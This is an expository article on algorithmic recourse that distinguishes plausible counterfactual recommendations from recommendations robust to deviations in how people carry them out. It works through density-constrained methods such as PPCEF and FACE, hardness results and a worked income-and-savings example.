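# Plausible counterfactuals and robust counterfactuals: two notions of plausibility in algorithmic recourse

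## Algorithmic recourse: what is recommended and what is carried out

Algorithmic recourse is a recommendation of changes that would turn a model's unfavourable decision about a person into a favourable one. Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail, and the people these models turn down want to know what would change the decision. Research on how to compute such recommendations has grown quickly since 2017, mostly within explainable machine learning.

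*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) opens with a typical case, in which a bank's model rejects a software engineer's mortgage application. She may ask why she was refused and what she can do to get the loan in future. Recourse deals chiefly with the second question. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses this focus on the future to distinguish recourse from contestation, which aims to change a decision already made. The engineer could contest the refusal by arguing that the bank should have decided otherwise, or seek recourse by changing her circumstances and applying again, perhaps a year later, when much else may have changed.

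The usual form of the recommendation comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which proposed telling a refused person the smallest change that would have produced a different outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused the loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. Researchers call the altered profile, here the one with £45,000, a counterfactual. The applicant can use it without understanding how the model works internally.

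### The standard problem

Write x for the person's present profile, a list of numbers such as income, savings and debt. The model computes a score f(x), and a classifier h turns the score into a decision: h(x) = 1, approval, if f(x) is above 0, and h(x) = 0, refusal, otherwise. A recourse method looks for a profile x' that the classifier approves and that lies as near to x as possible:

minimise d(x, x') subject to h(x') = 1,

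where d is some measure of distance. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, note that exact solutions may be practical only for certain types of classifier. For models with usable gradients, most methods solve a relaxed version, which Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, treat as the general formulation:

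minimise ℓ(f(x'), s) + λ · d(x, x').

The loss ℓ, usually a squared error, shrinks as the score of x' approaches a target s. The weight λ sets how heavily distance from the person's present profile is penalized. With a large λ, x' stays close to that profile and may fall short of approval. With a small λ, x' reaches the target score but may require larger changes from the person.

An example with one feature shows the shortfall. Suppose the person is at x = 0, the score is f(x') = x' − 1, so that approval begins at 1, and the distance is squared. With the target s = 0, exactly at the threshold, the method minimises (x' − 1)² + λx'². The minimum is at x' = 1/(1 + λ), which is below 1 for every positive λ. At λ = 0.1 the search stops at 0.91 and the bank would still refuse. Raising the target changes the solution to (1 + s)/(1 + λ), which passes the threshold once s exceeds λ. Other methods,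 including that of Wachter and colleagues, keep the target and adjust λ until the decision flips. In their formula, however, λ multiplies the loss instead of the distance, so they raise λ where the version above would require lowering it. Comparing λ across papers therefore requires checking which term it multiplies.

On complicated models the search can also get stuck before it reaches an approved profile, so its success rate needs to be measured. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 methods under common conditions, with at most 50 refused cases in each setting. The method of Wachter and colleagues found an approved profile for every case when the model was linear. With a neural network, it did so for 74 per cent of cases in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and 70 per cent in a dataset on credit default.

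Four terms describe what a recommendation has to achieve:

- Validity: the recommended profile gets the favourable decision, h(x') = 1. As a score, validity is the share of people for whom a method finds such a profile.
- Cost, or proximity: the distance d(x, x') between the present profile and the recommended one.
- Sparsity: the number of features that differ between x and x'. Fewer is better.
- Actionability: x' changes only features that the person can change, and only in possible directions. Age can go up; birthplace cannot change at all.

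Cost is the least settled of the four, because distance is used as a proxy for effort. Wachter and colleagues sum the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies across people. Changes in widely varying features therefore count for less, and summing absolute changes tends to leave most features untouched, which helps sparsity. Another proposal, which Karimi and colleagues describe, measures changes in percentiles, on the reasoning that a student can move from the 50th to the 55th percentile of school grades more easily than from the 90th to the 95th. An ordinary distance is also the same in both directions, while effort is not, since, as their survey notes, spending $500 is easier than saving it.

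A recommended profile also does not specify how to reach it. The survey distinguishes the profile that would have secured the loan from the actions that would have produced that profile. If the engineer takes a better-paid job, her savings will probably rise without any separate effort. Causal methods model such effects, but they require knowledge of how the features influence one another, which data alone generally cannot establish. Most of the methods in the survey assume that the person can change each feature independently.

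### Where the person actually ends up

All four terms describe x', but hardly anyone arrives at exactly x'. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore distinguish prescribed from implemented recourse. If a bank asks someone to earn $500 more, that person may get a promotion that brings $505 or $499.95. The prescribed profile is x' and the implemented profile is x' + ε, where ε is the deviation.

Falling five cents short can matter because a method that minimises distance goes no further past the approval threshold than necessary. Overshooting does not always help either. Jiang and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that an income of £55,000 would secure the loan, reaches £55,100, and is refused again. This could not happen with a linear model that rewards income, but it could with a model that has an irregular boundary. Jiang and colleagues also point out that someone who learns that a rise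 of £5,342.04 is needed has little control over the last digits.

Deviations can occur in features that the recommendation never mentioned. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) give the example of a bank that promises to approve a loan if the applicant increases their savings by a given amount. The applicant does so, but in the meantime their working hours have fallen slightly, and the model still predicts default. The bank can either break its promise or lend anyway, at a risk to itself and to a borrower who may go bankrupt. The researchers conclude that the recommendation should have allowed for such changes.

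A recommendation has implementation robustness if the decision stays favourable under such deviations. The survey by Jiang and colleagues distinguishes this from robustness to model changes, where the person reaches x' exactly but the bank has since retrained its model. The survey cites work by Maragno and colleagues showing that, at least for linear models, the two requirements are in general independent, so evidence about retraining cannot replace evidence about ε.

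### Two places for the word "plausible"

Researchers attach "plausible" both to x' and to ε, and the requirements that result are different.

A recommended profile x' is plausible if it resembles the profiles of real people. Methods commonly enforce this by requiring the estimated density of the data at x' to be at least some threshold δ. Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, call plausibility desirable but do not include it in their definition of recourse. Plausibility also differs from actionability. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa for a conference. Students with the same record but a different birthplace do get visas, so the profile with the other birthplace is plausible, but the student cannot act on it. Conversely, a person can take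 a series of possible steps and end up with a combination of features that almost nobody has.

When "plausible" is applied to ε, it describes which departures from the recommendation deserve attention. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use it this way when they ask that recourse withstand "plausible uncertainties". Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) also use it this way in *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, where they give more weight to deviations that lead to profiles common in the data. Their example of a deviation is a planned rise of $1,000 that inflation reduces to $990.

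Xuan and colleagues also state the distinction explicitly. At the end of their discussion of earlier work, they warn readers to keep apart "recourse that is robust against plausible noise and plausible recourse". They explain that they study plausible uncertainty in carrying out a recommendation, whereas other researchers consider plausibility while generating the recommendation and assume that the person then follows it perfectly. Their example of the second approach is PPCEF, a method that searches for counterfactuals with a high probability under the data and includes no noise. They make the point in a single paragraph, mainly to specify which problem they are working on.

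The two notions of plausibility need different evidence. To check whether x' is plausible, one needs data on past applicants and an estimate of their density. Whether a description of ε is plausible depends on what happens to people after they receive a recommendation, which a dataset of past applications may not contain. Using the density of the data to describe ε, as Xuan and colleagues do, is an assumption about how people depart from the recommendation.

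"Plausible" has other uses in the same literature. Jiang and colleagues use "plausible model changes" to mean updates to a model's parameters that stay within a small bound. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) work with plausible causal graphs. For example, the data on a mortgage applicant may not be enough to tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and a recommendation that works under one assumption can fail under the other. Neither use concerns how realistic x' is or how far the person strays from it.

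### An example with income and savings

A small invented example lets us compare the requirements by calculation. Each applicant has two features, income and savings, measured in standard deviations above the population average. The two features follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a correlation of 0.8. Xuan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar toy dataset, in which income and savings rise together.

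The calculations become simpler in rotated coordinates:

u = (income + savings)/√2 and v = (income − savings)/√2.

The coordinate u measures how well off a person is overall, and v measures how far income runs ahead of savings. The variance of u is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8 and that of v is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2. The covariance of u and v is zero, so in a Gaussian population they are independent. The population density is therefore

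p(u, v) = 0.265 · exp(−u²/3.6 − v²/0.4).

Rotation leaves distances unchanged, so the ordinary straight-line cost of a recommendation is the same in either pair of coordinates.

People spread widely along u and very little along v. A person with income 1 and savings 1 is at u = 1.41, v = 0, and a person with income 1 and savings −1 is at u = 0, v = 1.41. Both are equally far from the average person, but the density at the first profile is about 85 times as high, because few people earn well above the average and save well below it.

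The model approves an applicant when u exceeds 1, that is, when income and savings add up to more than 1.41. About 23 per cent of the population meets this condition. The score is f = u − 1, so v does not affect the decision. The applicant has average income and average savings, so x = (0, 0) and f(x) = −1, and the model refuses the applicant. Income and savings can each be changed independently of the other.

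The profile an applicant implements differs from the one the bank recommends by a random deviation ε. Whatever the recommendation, the components of ε are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. Because this noise is equally large in all directions, it has the same distribution in u and v as in income and savings. The invalidation rate is the probability that the model rejects the implemented profile.

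| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| x | present profile | (0, 0) |
| x' | recommended profile | any point with u above 1 |
| ε | deviation; the implemented profile is x' + ε | Gaussian, mean zero |
| f | score | u − 1 |
| h | classifier, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal | 1 when u exceeds 1 |
| σ | noise size, the standard deviation of ε in each direction | 0.3 |
| r | target invalidation rate, the highest acceptable chance of refusal | chosen case by case |
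| δ | density threshold, the lowest acceptable density at x' | chosen case by case |

Notation differs from paper to paper. Xuan and colleagues, for instance, write f for the classifier and δ for the distance between the current and recommended profiles.

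## Plausible recommendations: definitions and methods

Adding the density threshold δ to the standard recourse problem turns it into a search for realistic profiles. Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed this formulation, which several later methods use in the form

minimise d(x, x') subject to h(x') = y' and p(x'|y') ≥ δ.

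Here y' is the decision the person wants, called the target class, and p(x'|y') is the density of profiles among members of that class. A density measures how concentrated people are around a profile and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

The example with income and savings shows how the constraint changes a recommendation. The model refuses an applicant with income 1 and savings −1 (u = 0, v = 1.41). The nearest approved profile is just past u = 1, v = 1.41, at a distance of 1. Reaching it means raising both features by 0.71, to an income of 1.71 and savings of −0.29. Hardly anyone has that combination, as its population density is half a per cent of the peak.

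Now suppose δ is half the peak density. This is the median density, because in a Gaussian population with two features exactly half the people have profiles denser than this. The profiles that qualify fill the ellipse u²/3.6 + v²/0.4 ≤ 0.69, and the nearest approved one is at u = 1, v = 0.41, where income is 1.00 and savings are 0.42. The recommendation is now to leave income unchanged and raise savings by 1.42, so the distance grows from 1 to 1.42.

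A higher threshold δ shrinks the ellipse. Once δ exceeds 76 per cent of the peak density, the ellipse no longer reaches the approval line and no profile meets both requirements. A density constraint can therefore leave a person without recourse.

### Density over the target class or over everyone

The calculation above used the density of the whole population, both approved and refused. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* that this is not enough, because a dense region may belong to the class the person is trying to leave. In the example, the densest profile is the average one, which the model refuses. The requirement h(x') = y' rules out refused profiles, but it still allows a profile just across the decision boundary whose neighbours are mostly refused.

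In Artelt and Hammer's experiment with handwritten digits, most images altered without a density constraint still looked like the original digit, although the classifier assigned them the requested label. Such an image may be typical of handwritten digits in general, but a constraint on density over the target class excludes it because it is not typical of the digit the classifier assigns.

Researchers also differ on who belongs to the target class. *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PPCEF method, uses the labels in the training data to fit the density, such as whether a borrower repaid. *CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods, uses the labels the model predicts.

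In the income example, labelling people by the model's predictions puts everyone with u above 1 in the target class. The class density is then zero below the approval line and highest right at it. Suppose instead that the labels are recorded repayments, and that the chance of repaying is 50 per cent at u = 1 and rises with u along a cumulative normal curve with standard deviation 1. The density among people who repay then peaks at about u = 1.2, slightly inside the approved region, and some of these people are below the approval line. A method that seeks high density would therefore go further past the line with recorded labels than with predicted ones.

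Artelt and Hammer's formal definition uses the joint density p(x', y'), which equals the class density multiplied by the class's share of the population. A fixed δ is therefore harder to reach for members of a rare class. This effect disappears if δ is set from the class's own members, as in Artelt and Hammer's experiments, where δ is the median density of the target class's training cases.

### Looser versions of plausibility

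Many methods aim for realistic profiles without setting a threshold on an estimated density. The simplest returns the nearest real person whom the model approves. A related method, the Case-Based Counterfactual Explainer (CBCE), pairs similar people who received different outcomes and combines feature values from the pair. Every value in the result comes from a real case, but the combination may be new.

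Requiring recommendations to be real cases is weaker than requiring them to meet a median density threshold, because half of the real training cases in the target class fall below that threshold. A method could always recommend a real person's profile and still fail the density test about half the time.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, also want a realistic route to the recommended profile. Their method works as follows:

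1. It treats the training cases as points in a network and connects two cases if they lie within a set distance of each other.
2. It gives each connection a cost, usually the distance between the two cases times the negative logarithm of the density at their midpoint. A step of length 0.5 costs 0.80 where the density is 0.2 and 1.96 where it is 0.02.
3. It selects as possible destinations the cases that the model approves with enough confidence and whose density exceeds a threshold.
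4. It finds the cheapest route from the person's profile to one of these destinations.

A bank can delete connections that represent impossible steps, such as those between people of different sex, and an applicant can delete those that represent steps they are unwilling to take, such as getting divorced. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied FACE to an image of a handwritten zero and asked for an eight, the route passed through a series of other zeros before reaching an eight.

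FACE measures density over all the data, so a destination that passes its threshold may not be typical of approved people. It also checks density only at the midpoint of each connection, so it can miss a gap elsewhere along the line. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) proposes a strict test, which requires every point on the line to exceed the density threshold, and a looser one, which uses the average density along the line. Artelt and Hammer object that FACE can recommend only profiles from the training set, which is a serious limit where data are sparse. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) removes that limit by planning the route over a learned density.

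Other methods score how unusual a profile is. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) compares the density of data around a profile with the density around its neighbours. A score near 1 means the profile fits in, and a score well above 1 marks an outlier. Because the comparison is local, a profile in a sparse but evenly populated region can get a normal score. DACE includes LOF as a term in the objective it minimises.

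Another test uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a profile and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is usually poor for profiles unlike the training data. The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) uses the reconstruction error to keep x' close to known data. Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes (CEGP) also pulls x' towards the average compressed form of nearby cases from the target class. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) groups these autoencoder methods separately from methods that place x' in dense areas.

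Artelt and Hammer call the autoencoder approach promising but note that it guarantees neither plausibility nor validity, because the search trades both off against distance. They add that a good autoencoder is hard to train on little data. LOF also gives no guarantee when it is only one term in a sum.

### One convex problem per component

A density threshold is hard to enforce exactly because the profiles that meet it can form separate regions. If the data form two clusters, for example, there may be two such regions, and a search that starts near one can miss a closer solution in the other. Artelt and Hammer therefore solve a separate problem for each cluster.

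They start from a Gaussian mixture, which describes the target class as m overlapping Gaussian clusters, called components. The mixture density at a profile is the sum of the components' densities, each weighted by its share π of the class. Artelt and Hammer replace the sum with its largest term:

p̂(x') = maxⱼ πⱼ N(x'; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

where μⱼ and Σⱼ are the mean and covariance of component j. Since the terms are all positive, the largest can never exceed the sum, and the sum can be at most m times the largest. A profile that passes the threshold under p̂ therefore also passes under the full mixture. The reverse can fail, so the method may reject a few profiles that lie between clusters and would have qualified.

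For a single component the constraint πⱼ N(x'; μⱼ, Σⱼ) ≥ δ becomes, after taking logarithms,

(x' − μⱼ)ᵀ Σⱼ⁻¹ (x' − μⱼ) + cⱼ ≤ −2 log δ,

where cⱼ collects the constants. The profiles that satisfy it fill an ellipsoid, of which the ellipse in the income example is a two-dimensional case. An ellipsoid is convex, meaning that it has no gaps or dents. If the approved region and the distance function are convex too, standard software can find the nearest qualifying profile and confirm that it is the nearest. Artelt and Hammer solve this problem once for each component, because they cannot know in advance which one contains the best solution, and keep the closest result. The approach works for linear classifiers and for decision trees, whose approved region consists of boxes that are each convex.

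They tested it on five small datasets with softmax regression (a linear classifier) and a decision tree. The constraint raised the density in every case and added little time per recommendation, for example increasing it from 30 to 70 milliseconds. But the recommended changes became much larger. On the Iris dataset with softmax regression, the median log-density rose from −34.55 to −0.75 and the median distance from 1.80 to 4.06. On the Wine dataset with a decision tree, the distance rose from 3.92 to 66.92. On house prices with softmax regression, the distance nearly doubled, from 5.0 to 9.54, while the log-density barely improved, from −39.51 to −38.12.

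Artelt and Hammer also prove that the density constraint can make the classifier irrelevant. If the classifier already approves the nearest profile that is dense enough in the target class, the requirement h(x') = y' changes nothing, and every classifier that approves this profile produces the same recommendation. They think this happened on Iris, where the distance was 4.06 with both models, although it differed between them without the constraint. On Wine, the two models still gave different distances with the constraint, 49.59 and 66.92. Where the theorem applies, the recommendation shows an applicant what successful people look like but almost nothing about the model's decision boundary.

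### Learning the density with a normalizing flow

Wielopolski and colleagues note that the mixture approach requires choosing the number of components in advance, that Gaussian clusters may fit the data badly, and that the fit gets harder as the number of features grows. The convex formulation also excludes neural networks. PPCEF replaces the mixture with a normalizing flow and the constrained problem with one that gradient descent can solve.

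A normalizing flow starts from a simple distribution, normally a standard Gaussian, and reshapes it with a series of reversible functions until it resembles the data. Because each function is reversible, one can trace any profile x back to its starting point z, look up the density of z, and correct for how much the functions stretched or squeezed the space on the way. For example, if x = 2z, the same population spreads over twice the range, so the density at x is half the density at z. With many functions and many features, the correction becomes a sum:

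log p(x|y) = log p(z) − Σₖ log |det Jₖ|.

The matrix Jₖ holds the derivatives of the k-th function, and its determinant measures how much that function expands volume. The functions take the class label y as an input, so a single network provides a density for each class. Training adjusts the functions to make the observed cases as likely as possible.

PPCEF uses a masked autoregressive flow, which shifts and scales each feature by amounts that depend on the features before it, so the determinant is the product of the scaling factors. Unlike many other generative models that can produce realistic profiles, a flow also gives the density of a particular profile directly.

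Once the flow is ready, PPCEF keeps it fixed and moves x' by gradient descent, starting from the person's present profile, to minimise

d(x, x') + λ(ℓᵥ + ℓₚ),

where

ℓᵥ = max(0.5 + m − P(y'|x'), 0) and ℓₚ = max(δ − p(x'|y'), 0).

P(y'|x') is the classifier's probability for the desired decision, m is a small margin, and λ weights the penalties instead of the distance. Each penalty is a hinge loss, which shrinks steadily as x' approaches the requirement and stays at zero once x' meets it. With a margin of 0.01, a profile with an approval probability of 0.44 has a validity penalty of 0.07, and one with 0.52 has none. Wielopolski and colleagues follow Artelt and Hammer in setting δ to the median density of the training data.

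The hinge keeps x' closer to the person than the usual alternative, cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence rises after the decision has flipped and so pushes x' further away. In a comparison on the Law dataset, which contains law students' exam scores and grades, the average straight-line (L2) distance was 0.60 with cross-entropy and 0.23 with the hinge. The hinge does not push x' beyond the margin, so x' moves further from the approval line only if the density requirement pushes it in that direction.

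Because the constraints are now penalties, λ must be large enough to enforce them. On the Law dataset, λ = 1 produced an approved profile for 48 per cent of people, λ = 2 for 99 per cent and λ = 5 for everyone. Larger values increased the distance, and Wielopolski and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments.

### How PPCEF performed

Wielopolski and colleagues tested PPCEF on seven datasets with only numerical features, each with 178 to 10,459 cases and 2 to 64 features. One was Law, and the others covered home-equity credit applications (Heloc), company audits, wines, handwritten digits and two sets of artificial data. The classifiers were logistic regression, a three-layer neural network, and NODE, a neural version of an ensemble of decision trees. They rescaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over five splits of the data.

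On Law with logistic regression, every method found an approved profile for everyone. The methods differed in how many of these profiles had a class density above the median threshold and in how far the profiles were from the person's own.

| Method | Share meeting the density threshold | L2 distance | Sum of absolute changes (L1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 100% | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| CBCE | 49% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
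| CEGP | 49% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Artelt and Hammer | 40% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 39% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| CEM | 26% | 0.31 | 0.33 |

PPCEF's recommendations were both closer and denser than those of Wachter and colleagues' method. They were also denser than those of Artelt and Hammer's method, but farther away. The straight-line distance was 15 per cent longer and the sum of absolute changes was 85 per cent larger, so PPCEF spread its changes over more features. CBCE's 49 per cent is about what one would expect from profiles that resemble randomly chosen real cases.

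Artelt and Hammer's method enforces a median density threshold under a Gaussian mixture, but the score is based on that threshold under PPCEF's own normalizing flow. This can explain why the method scores only 40 per cent.

PPCEF met the density threshold in at least 98 per cent of cases with every dataset and classifier. Artelt and Hammer's method found no solutions for the Heloc dataset, which has 23 features. With logistic regression on the digits dataset, which has 64 features, PPCEF changed the features by a total of 8.27, compared with 2.47 for Wachter and colleagues' method.

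Fewer profiles were valid when the classifier was complex. With the neural network, 92 per cent of PPCEF's profiles on Heloc and 95 per cent on Law got the favourable decision. The remaining applicants would receive a profile that looks typical of successful people but that the model still refuses. Wielopolski and colleagues suggest that such a profile might still be a useful insight, but it is not recourse, because a person who reaches it exactly still gets refused.

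The results also show that measures of plausibility can disagree. On Heloc with logistic regression, all of PPCEF's profiles passed the density test, and they were also normal according to Isolation Forest, a different outlier measure. Yet their average LOF was about 65 million, which would make them extreme outliers. The value is probably so large because the data contain many identical rows, which make the local density around a real case almost infinite by comparison. CBCE's average LOF was 1.10, so ranking the two methods by LOF alone would reverse their order under the density test.

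### Developments since PPCEF

Later papers keep the density constraint but vary the threshold, the estimator and the search. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) extends PPCEF to recommend the same direction of change to a whole group. It sets δ at the first quartile of the training densities instead of the median, so three-quarters of real cases would pass. "Plausible" is therefore a considerably weaker claim here than in the PPCEF paper.

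Tan and colleagues estimate density by training a classifier with an extra class made of random noise. The more easily the classifier can tell a profile from noise, the denser the real data around that profile. If the noise is uniform, an ideal classifier's score for the target class minus its score for noise equals the log-density plus a constant. Their method, DensityFlow, moves x to x' along a continuous path. They first define the density penalty along the entire path but, to save computation, apply it only at the endpoint. The path is used only to compute x' and, unlike a FACE route, does not represent steps for the person to take. They also want recommendations to hold across several well-trained models for the same task, and they list this requirement separately from robustness to model changes.

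For images, *CounterFlow* (2026) starts from the same constraint on the target class's density and approximates it with flow matching, a generative model that learns to transform one distribution into another. The density threshold motivates the method, but the method does not explicitly test each output against it.

*ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) is designed for cases in which each query to the model costs money, such as when a bank rents a credit model from another company. It builds an approximate model from a few queries and uses it to choose the next profile to try. Any candidate that LOF marks as an outlier receives an infinite penalty, however close it is to the original profile. This is stricter than a weighted LOF term, but it does not set a minimum density.

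Guerrero and Rojas compared ACE with three other methods on eight datasets, using a random forest as the model to explain. On a dataset of blood donors, ACE needed 63 queries on average, against 1,091 for BayCon, which also builds an approximate model. ACE's average plausibility score was 0.85, against 0.32 for BayCon, on a scale based on LOF where 1 means normal. BayCon's recommendations were closer to the person. ACE's average was below 1, so some of its recommendations were not typical profiles, despite the infinite penalty. This may be because its final step draws a new grid of points, keeps those nearest the decision boundary, and chooses among them by distance.

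ACE's search penalises the gap between the model's estimated approval probability and the decision boundary of 0.5, so a profile with a high approval probability scores worse than one that barely passes. Its outputs can therefore be plausible by LOF but have almost no margin for error.

### How hard it is to find the nearest plausible profile

Theoretical work explains why most of these methods return a good solution instead of the best one. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) represent plausibility as a detector that returns 1 for realistic profiles and 0 for the rest. For profiles made of yes-or-no features, they ask whether changing at most k features can flip the decision while keeping the profile plausible.

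Without the detector, this is easy for a linear classifier. One switches features in order of how much each switch would raise the score, until the decision changes. If the detector is a neural network, the problem becomes NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. This is because a neural network can encode any logical formula. A detector could accept exactly the profiles that satisfy a complicated formula, and finding a plausible profile would then require solving that formula. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that the difficulty of explaining the detector dominates that of the combined problem.

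Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey such results and prove that approximate answers can be just as hard to find. They consider the weighted problem, loss plus λ times cost, for neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models with discrete features. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. These theorems do not include plausibility, but adding it cannot make the worst case easier, because the plausibility detector could be one that accepts every profile. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that for some definitions of an explanation, even checking whether a proposed one qualifies is co-NP-complete, and so also thought to be intractable in general.

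The hardness results cover discrete features and worst cases, so they don't contradict Artelt and Hammer's efficient method, which relies on continuous features, a convex approved region and a detector made of a few ellipsoids. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features with non-convex models as largely unexplored, and this is PPCEF's setting whenever it explains a neural network. PPCEF can verify that the profile its gradient search finds is approved and dense, but not that it is the closest such profile. Some of the extra distance in its results may therefore come from the search rather than the density requirement. Artelt and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for reasonably good explanations and study average cases.

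### What a density constraint guarantees

When a density-constrained method succeeds, the model approves x' and the estimated density at x' is at least δ. Both the approval and the density estimate depend on the models the researcher fitted. On held-out Heloc data, Wielopolski and colleagues found an average log-density of 22.4 with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of density on each training case, and 28.7 with their flow. That gap corresponds to a factor of about 500 in density. Setting δ to a median density under the same estimator removes the difference in overall level, but the two estimators can still assign high density to different profiles.

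The guarantee also applies only to x'. Neither the density threshold nor the requirement h(x') = y' restricts the model's decision at x' + ε, however small ε is. In the income example, both recommendations for the applicant with high income and low savings lie on the approval line, u = 1. The density constraint only moved the recommendation along that line, from v = 1.41 to v = 0.41. Applicants become more common towards the average profile, which is on the refused side. If this applicant follows the plausible recommendation but ends up slightly below it on both income and savings, by the same amount, the model refuses them, even though their profile is more common among applicants than the recommended one.

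## Arguments for and against requiring plausible recommendations

The case for a density constraint rests on the recommended profile itself. (Whether density can describe deviations, as Xuan and colleagues propose, is a separate question.) Poyiadzi and colleagues made this case when they introduced FACE, and it has three steps:

1. A recommendation helps a person only if they can reach the recommended profile and can trust that it will serve them once they are there.
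2. People can neither reach nor trust a profile unlike any real case.
3. Recommendations should therefore lie where data are dense.

An insurer might advise a life insurance applicant with a severe disability to do more sport, or a bank might tell low-skilled mortgage applicants to double their salary, which may be hard unless they first improve their skills. Poyiadzi and colleagues, who give these examples, expect customers to lose trust after such advice. They also point out that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near the decision boundary. An applicant might therefore do everything the bank asked, get the loan and then default.

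The first two steps of the argument only rule out profiles unlike any real case. A median density threshold like PPCEF's also rules out half of all real cases. Justifying that threshold requires a stronger premise, that people can reach and trust denser profiles more easily than less dense ones.

### Reaching the recommended profile

Whether a person can reach a profile depends on where they start, whereas the density at x' is the same for every starting point. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, define a person's reachable set as every profile they can get to through possible actions:

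R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)},

where A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with profile x. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one, and adding two years to an account history also makes its owner two years older. An auditor lists the profiles in R(x) and checks the model's decision on each. If the model refuses them all, the person has no recourse.

Their smallest example shows that a common profile can be impossible to reach. A lender uses two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. The most accurate model refuses only people with a yes on both. In a dataset of 150 people, the three approved profiles have 35, 36 and 37 members, so all three are common. The 42 refused people can reach none of them, because they would have to become younger or undo an earlier application.

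Conversely, a person may be able to reach a rare profile. The nearest approved profile for the applicant with high income and low savings (income 1.71, savings −0.29) had 0.5% of the peak density. An applicant could reach it by getting a promotion and saving some of the extra pay. A method that searches only observed cases may miss such a profile and wrongly report that the person has no options, a failure that Kothari and colleagues call a blindspot.

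In tests on three credit datasets, between 0.2 and 31.3 per cent of refused people had no approved profile in their reachable set, depending on the dataset and the model. The figure was 22.3 per cent on the Heloc dataset with XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees. DiCE, a popular recourse method, recommended impossible changes to 42.1 per cent of the people this model refused, or nearly three-quarters of those who received any recommendation.

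DiCE does not require its recommended profiles to lie in dense regions of the data, and such a constraint would have prevented some of these errors. No real person has an account older than they are, so the density at such a profile is close to zero. A density constraint can therefore exclude combinations that are impossible for everyone, but it cannot exclude a profile that is common among other people and unreachable for this person.

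That second problem can affect whole groups. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) cite a British model for allocating donor livers that ruled out all young patients, however ill. Profiles of older patients who qualify may be common, but a young patient cannot adopt one. For linear models, their method finds such groups from the model and a description of the population, without data on individuals.

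FACE addresses the objection by finding a route through real cases. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* describes the link between such a route and actionability as a hypothesis. This hypothesis is weak when the data are a snapshot, because neighbouring cases are then different people, and nobody may ever have moved from one to the next. For example, a chain of applicants aged 60, 59 and 58 forms a dense route to a younger age, which no applicant can follow. Deleting impossible connections prevents this, and Poyiadzi and colleagues call the knowledge needed to do so essential. Density shows only that people exist along the route, so its feasibility depends on these deletions.

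Even a complete list of rules that hold for everyone misses personal circumstances. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, note that getting another degree may be feasible for someone with time and money but much harder for someone without them. For this reason, Kothari and colleagues say that an audit based on such rules can show that a model is harmful but cannot certify that it is safe.

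### Trusting the recommended profile

The argument that density supports trust is stronger. Suppose the bank in the income example has records of 10,000 past applicants. On average, fewer than one of them lies within 0.1 standard deviations of the nearest approved profile, while about 42 lie that close to the plausible alternative (income 1.00, savings 0.42). If the bank knows whether those 42 repaid, it can estimate the repayment rate there with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. At the nearest approved profile, its prediction is an extrapolation.

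A recommendation supported by more data does not necessarily give the applicant a better chance of repaying, however. If that chance depends only on u, as in the earlier version of the example, it is 50 per cent at both profiles, and the denser recommendation only lets the bank estimate it more accurately. FACE deals with the risk of default through its separate confidence requirement, which was 75 per cent in the experiment on artificial data.

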